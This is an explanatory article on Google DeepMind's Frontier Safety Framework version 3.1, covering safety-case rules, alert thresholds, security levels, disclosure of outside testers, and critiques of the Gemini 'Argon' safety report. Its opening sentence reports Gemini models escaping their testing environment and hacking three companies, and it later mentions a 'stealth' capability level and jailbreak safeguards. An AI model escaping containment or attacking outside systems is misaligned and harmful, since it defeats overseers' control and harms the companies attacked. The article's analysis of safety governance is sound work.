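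Engadget cites a September 2026 Wall Street Journal report that Gemini models had escaped their testing environment and hacked three companies. Google said it wanted to improve its safeguards before giving more people access to Argon, including the isolation of its test environments and monitoring for misalignment.

### Alerts and safety cases under version 3.1

Version 2 required an approved safety case only before general availability, so a preview could come out first. Version 3.1 applies to external deployment of any kind. Google must test a new frontier model before its first external deployment, and if the model has reached a critical level, the responsible internal body must also accept a safety case. If this rule had applied in March 2025, Google could not have used the "experimental" label to postpone its tests of 2.5 Pro.

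Google may skip the full assessment for low-risk deployments, such as releases to a small number of trusted testers, if its internal reviewers would find the remaining risk acceptable even for a model at a critical level. Axios reports that Google counts its expanded access for biosecurity researchers and governments as low-risk. This exception weakens the rule more as such groups grow.

An alert still requires a response plan. If the model remains far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This is sensible when a test has become too easy, as the hard cyber challenges had, but it also lets Google respond to a warning by making the next one less likely. Google doesn't publish most of its thresholds, so outsiders could not tell whether a change corrected for an easy test or merely made warnings less likely.

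Under version 3.1, Google may also treat the extra risk from releasing a model as lower if another company already offers a similar model with weaker safeguards. This reasoning is sound for a single release, because an attacker would choose the easier model. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

Google slightly raised its recommended security for the CBRN and cyber levels to "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's level 2 plus protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. This is closer to, but still below, the level 3 that Stein-Perlman wanted for models like Deep Think.

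### How outsiders judged the framework and the reports

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares developers by what they disclose, including the scope of their tests and whether they explain their methods. On cyber risks, it credits Google with describing the test environment and giving baselines. This comparison favors companies that disclose more, but it does not establish whether their tests justify their conclusions. A company could fully describe its end-to-end attack exercises and still be wrong to conclude from them that its model provides no uplift.

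An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, points out that version 3.1 is the only version Google published without a press release. The lack of a press release is a minor fault in itself, but version 3.1 moved the stealth level out of the critical category, and people who followed only Google's announcements would have missed that change.

A reader of Zvi's blog could not understand why Google kept the names of Gemini 3 Pro's outside testers secret, since named testers could at least confirm the basic facts when the model came out. Google did make one improvement on its reporting for 2.5 Pro, saying that the outside findings informed its decision on the critical levels. But without names, nobody could ask the testers whether they agreed with Google's summary. When Google announced Argon, it said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process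 for access before release, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. In 2025, by contrast, it had taken five months to disclose that the British institute received 2.5 Pro.

Zvi welcomed the length of the Argon report but found it frustrating because it often focused on the wrong details and gave scores he could not interpret. He accused Google of switching its comparisons between two older models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so that Argon always came out ahead, most clearly on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users. He also called the presentation of the thresholds sloppy and confusing.

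Google did address one old complaint, that it had published almost nothing about how well Deep Think's safeguards resisted attack. The Argon report has eight pages on misuse safeguards, with separate sections on jailbreaks for cyber harm and for chemical and biological harm. Zvi still found the description of the safeguards themselves vague, which he attributed to trade secrets.

He worries more about the move from fixed thresholds to "holistic" assessments, in which a company runs many tests and then forms an overall judgement. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to look safe. So far he has found the practical decisions of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reasonable, but he notes that none of the three is willing to commit in advance.
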